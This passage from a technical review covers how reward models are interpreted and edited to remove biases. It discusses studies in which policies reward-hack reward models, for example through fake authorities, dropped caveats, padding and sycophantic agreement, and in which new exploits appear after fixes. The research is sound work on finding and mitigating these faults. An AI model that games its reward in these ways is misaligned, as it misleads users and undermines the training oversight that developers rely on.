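The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% for the earlier version. It got 8% of the pairs wrong that the earlier version had got right. Revel and colleagues call this 26% "alignment resistance", but in some of these pairs the human label may be wrong and the model right. Where GPT-4 Turbo saw a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. But the two language models could share a bias that people lack, so a person would have to reread the disputed pairs to check whether the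 labels are wrong.

As a further check, the researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. When rewriting made the chosen answer's tone less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%, so the model was partly rewarding tone.

The regression can detect only the features that someone thought to tag. If harmless answers are often apologetic and no tag covers apologies, the weight on harmlessness will include any reward for apologising. The weight also comes from a minority of the data, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Some tags changed when a different language model assigned them.

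### Compressing preferences into principles

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce existing labels. A language model reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to every pair, voting for one answer or marking the principle irrelevant. The final list contains the principles whose correct votes most outnumber their wrong ones.

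To check a list, the researchers gave it to an LLM judge and measured how well the judge predicted labels that had not been used to write it. A judge that already shared the annotators' preferences would do well without a list, so they also reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between answers. This made the correct principles contradict the judge's usual preferences. With principles extracted from 324 reversed pairs, the judge matched 61% of the remaining labels, compared with 34% without the principles. The principles therefore captured some, but far from all, of the information in the labels.

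The method can also expose preferences that a developer might not want. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on about 13,000 human choices from three datasets. A principle favouring numbered lists predicted 73% of the choices it applied to in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to reject such answers.

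Findeis and colleagues warn that the principles only correlate with the choices, and that several lists may explain the same data equally well. For example, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more thorough answer" could reproduce the same labels, but only the first would favor an answer padded with repetition. The check also depends on the judge's ability to follow the principles. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the same lists that helped GPT-4o.

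The researchers mainly studied human choices, but the method works with labels from any source. A developer could have a reward model choose between the answers in each pair, extract principles from its choices, and compare them with the principles extracted from the annotators' labels. A principle that appeared only in the reward model's list might be a shortcut or a bias inherited from the base model.

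### Letting people edit the inferences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a preference model while it learns from their choices. For films, a language model wrote reasons why someone might prefer each film in a pair, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity. It also judged which of two films ranked higher on each dimension. For each dimension, a regression then found the direction in the films' embeddings that best matched these rankings. The model represents a person's taste as ten weights, one per dimension, each with a plain-language description.

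Two preregistered experiments tested this, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences and could keep or remove them. Others could change the strength of each inference, for instance from "like" to "indifferent".

The researchers checked the inferences by predicting choices they had left out when fitting the model. Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows how much participants' edits added to this.

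| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change its strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 is not distinguishable from zero, yet participants who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the summaries of their taste that used their edits. So people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

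These were small models of individual people's preferences, not reward models used to train an assistant. The team also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with people. These dimensions captured 6% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, compared with 15 to 17% in the other three domains. Much of that variation, such as differences in topic, may be irrelevant to preferences, but with a figure this low, the dimensions could still miss many preferences.

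### A reward model built from nameable features

A regression or a list of principles describes a reward model from the outside. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead presents SARM, a reward model that computes its scores from features people can inspect.

The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity halfway through a Llama 3 model. It represents this activity with a large set of features, about 65,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, of which fewer than 200 are active at once. They then removed the later layers of the network and made the score a weighted sum:

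score = sum of (strength of feature × weight of feature)

The feature weights and the remaining layers of Llama were trained on ordinary preference pairs, while the autoencoder was kept fixed. GPT-4o then named the features based on passages that activated them. A feature named for harmful actions and advice had a negative weight, and one named for calculations and programming had a positive weight.

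To check whether a feature did what its name suggested, Zhang and colleagues picked the one most associated with safe answers in one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different benchmark, the scores of correct answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight always changes the scores of answers in which the feature is active, so this result shows that the feature was active mainly in correct safety answers, including ones from a new source.

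The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. One of the passages used to name the "ethical considerations" feature is just an invitation to ask more questions. The feature may partly detect chatbots' polite closing lines, in which case its positive weight would reward a stock phrase mislabeled as ethics. A name based on a few passages is also weak evidence of how the feature behaves on the unusual answers a policy may produce during training.

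Making SARM's features readable does not seem to have made its scores less accurate. Its largest version scored 73.6% on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 68.4% for a version with a random layer of the same size in place of the trained autoencoder. An ordinary Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8%, although a newer Skywork model reached 84.1%.

### How to remove a direction from a score

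A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a reward model can retrain the model on counterfactual examples or edit the last step of its calculation. Most reward models turn the prompt and answer into a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and then compute the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights form the scoring vector.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the first measuring how sound an answer is and the second how polished. The scoring vector is (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the two numbers. A sound, plain answer at (3, 1) scores 4 and a polished but weaker answer at (2, 3) scores 5, so the reward model wrongly ranks the weaker answer higher.

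To edit the model, a developer chooses a direction p of length 1 and subtracts some of the scoring vector's component along it:

new w = w − α × (w · p) × p

Here w is the scoring vector, and α is the strength of the edit. The dot product w · p multiplies the matching numbers in w and p and adds the results. At α = 1, the edit removes all of w's component along p, so moving an answer along p no longer changes its score.

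| Direction p | α | New scoring vector | Sound answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | (1, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Polish alone: (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| From the sound answer to the polished one: (−0.45, 0.89) | 1 | (1.2, 0.6) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| From the sound answer to the polished one: (−0.45, 0.89) | 1.5 | (1.3, 0.4) | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish mixed with soundness: (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.36 | −0.04 |

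If the developer can isolate polish, the edit works well. If the direction comes from comparing the two answers, an edit at α = 1 only produces a tie, because it removes everything that distinguished their scores. Making the sound answer win takes a stronger edit, which penalises the change from the first answer to the second. In the last row, the sound answer still wins, but the direction overlaps with soundness, so the edit also removes 84% of the model's sensitivity to soundness, which the developer wanted it to reward.

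### Which biases yielded to a linear edit

Fein and colleagues tried such edits on the five reward models they had tested for shortcuts. To find the direction for a feature, they took the average hidden state of answers with the feature and subtracted the average for answers without it. For hedging, for example, the two sets of answers differed only in an opening expression of doubt. They removed the direction from the hidden state rather than from the scoring vector, but both methods give the same score when the last step is linear.

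After the length edit, the four newer models scored a padded correct answer to a mathematics problem above a wrong one 76% of the time on average, up from 66%. Their accuracy with concise correct answers stayed at 80%. The fifth model, which is older, had favoured length. Its rate for padded correct answers fell from 84% to 47%, about the same as its rate for concise ones.

**Overconfidence.** The edit also removed nearly all of the average penalty for hedging a correct answer. The edited models still preferred the direct answer on questions they got right, but usually preferred the hedged one on questions they got wrong. The original preference for confidence had apparently hidden some information about which answers were doubtful.

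A related edit targeted labels of low, medium or high confidence, and its best strength varied between models. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for a Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for a Llama-based one. At half strength, it helped the Qwen-based model and left the Llama-based one almost unchanged.

Every model's accuracy changed when the correct option was moved to a different position in a multiple-choice list. For the older model, the edit reduced the spread in accuracy across positions on mathematics questions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The newer models were less biased before the edit and improved little or not at all.

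The edit failed most clearly on sycophancy, leaving most of it in place while removing useful agreement. Ai2's reward model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 52% of the time before the edit and 50% after, on average across four tests. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with a user's correct suggestion fell from 82% to 28%.

A separate test helps explain the failure. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the hidden state, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length in Ai2's model, the first classifier was almost perfect and the second did little better than guessing, so one direction held nearly all the information. But no classifier could cleanly separate agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones. This fits the account of sycophancy in which a reward model learns to reward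 agreement in general because it can't reliably identify which users are right. A linear edit can't remove only the reward for agreeing with mistaken users if the two kinds of agreement aren't clearly separated in the hidden state.

To test whether reward models favour the style of particular language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, then correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured the style of one Qwen model, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Removing a single direction did not reliably erase the information about style, so they class this bias, like sycophancy, as resistant to simple linear edits.

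The edits had little effect on overall accuracy. Combining the edits for length, hedging and order lowered average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test ruled out only a loss of more than 5 points, which would be serious for a leading reward model.

### Editing out known reward hacks

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) targets answers that look like good work but contain a serious fault. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of sound and faulty answers covering 13 kinds of fault. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce a single fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs.

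Eight open reward models chose the sound answer 68% to 84% of the time overall, but some did far worse on particular faults. When the fault was missing caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time.

For each reward model, the researchers picked the three or four professional categories in which it did worst. They collected the training pairs that fooled the model and averaged the change in hidden state from the sound answer to the faulty one. This gave one direction per category. HARVE then subtracts the part of the scoring vector that lies in the space spanned by these directions:

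new w = w − α × P × w

P is the matrix that projects a vector onto that space. With a single direction, the formula matches the one in the two-number example. The researchers selected strengths between 1.1 and 2.5. The example shows why these are all above 1, since at α = 1 the average fooled pair in each category would only tie.

According to the paper's text, HARVE raised the rate of choosing the sound answer by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted categories, averaged over the eight models. The individual results in its main table average to a gain of about 24 points, from 62% to 86%. The text also reports a gain of 13.7 points over the better of two versions retrained on the same kind of examples. The researchers tested on pairs they had not used to find the directions.

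The effect on other categories was mixed. Three of the eight models got slightly worse, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, according to the paper's table, although its text says all eight improved. On RM-Bench, one model's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on hard chat questions but fell from 36% to 29% on hard mathematics. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing how strong to make each edit, so that benchmark is not a fully independent check.

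HARVE takes little compute because it changes only the scoring vector, but someone must first find the fault and write examples of it. A developer also learns little from it about why the model made the mistake. In one experiment, removing a general direction for style and elaboration had almost no average effect on accuracy in the targeted categories, while removing the full directions raised it by about 17 points. The full directions therefore contain more than style, but the researchers did not describe the rest.

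### Does the correction survive training?

Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against their edited reward models, and tests on fixed pairs of answers can't show what such a policy would learn. HARVE removes three or four directions from a space with thousands, so a policy can still raise its score along any other direction that the scoring vector rewards, including ones that were harmless in the test answers. HARVE also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so a fake citation written in an unfamiliar way might change the hidden state in a way the edit doesn't remove.

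Fein and colleagues also used the reward model with their length edit to choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the edit did not reduce accuracy under that much optimisation pressure. But best-of-64 can only choose among answers that the original model already writes.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that edits a reward model's scoring vector for attributes on a prepared list, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The method chooses which edits to apply to each new dataset without using the dataset's labels. The researchers trained two small policies with GRPO, one against an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model and the other against its edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers.

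| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

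The edit reduced both verbosity and sycophancy without lowering judged quality, which is encouraging. But the experiment covers one reward model and two small policies. It also doesn't show whether the policies became less willing to agree with users who were right, a side effect of the sycophancy edit in the earlier tests. Both faults were on the method's list, so a new fault outside the list would show up only if it lowered the general quality rating.

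Correcting one bias can redirect optimisation pressure towards others, as Lamparth and colleagues argue, so there is good reason to look for new faults afterwards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem after retraining. The researchers turned exploits that a policy had found into about 15,000 new preference pairs and added them to the roughly 30,000 in the original training set. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data, but when they trained a policy against it, scores on a separate evaluation rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits this policy found were different from those found with the original reward model.

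That experiment retrained the whole reward model on thousands of examples, so it doesn't directly show that a linear edit would fail in the same way. But an edit to a few directions seems unlikely to be more thorough than retraining.

An edit can also shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, which makes the edited model harder to compare fairly with the original. For one Skywork model, Fein and colleagues' hedging edit reduced the average gap between right and wrong answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the usual KL penalty and the same β, a policy trained against the edited model would be under roughly a quarter of the optimisation pressure. It might look less prone to reward hacking simply because it had moved less from its starting point. GRPO avoids much of this problem by dividing by the spread of the scores, but with other methods a developer should compare policies at similar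 KL divergences.

A developer could check for substitution by repeating SEAL's regression on answers from several stages of policy training, tagging both the features the edit targeted and others it did not. If the weight on confidence grew after an edit for length, that would be an early sign of substitution. People would still need to read some of the highest-scoring answers, because the policy may have found a feature that nobody thought to tag.
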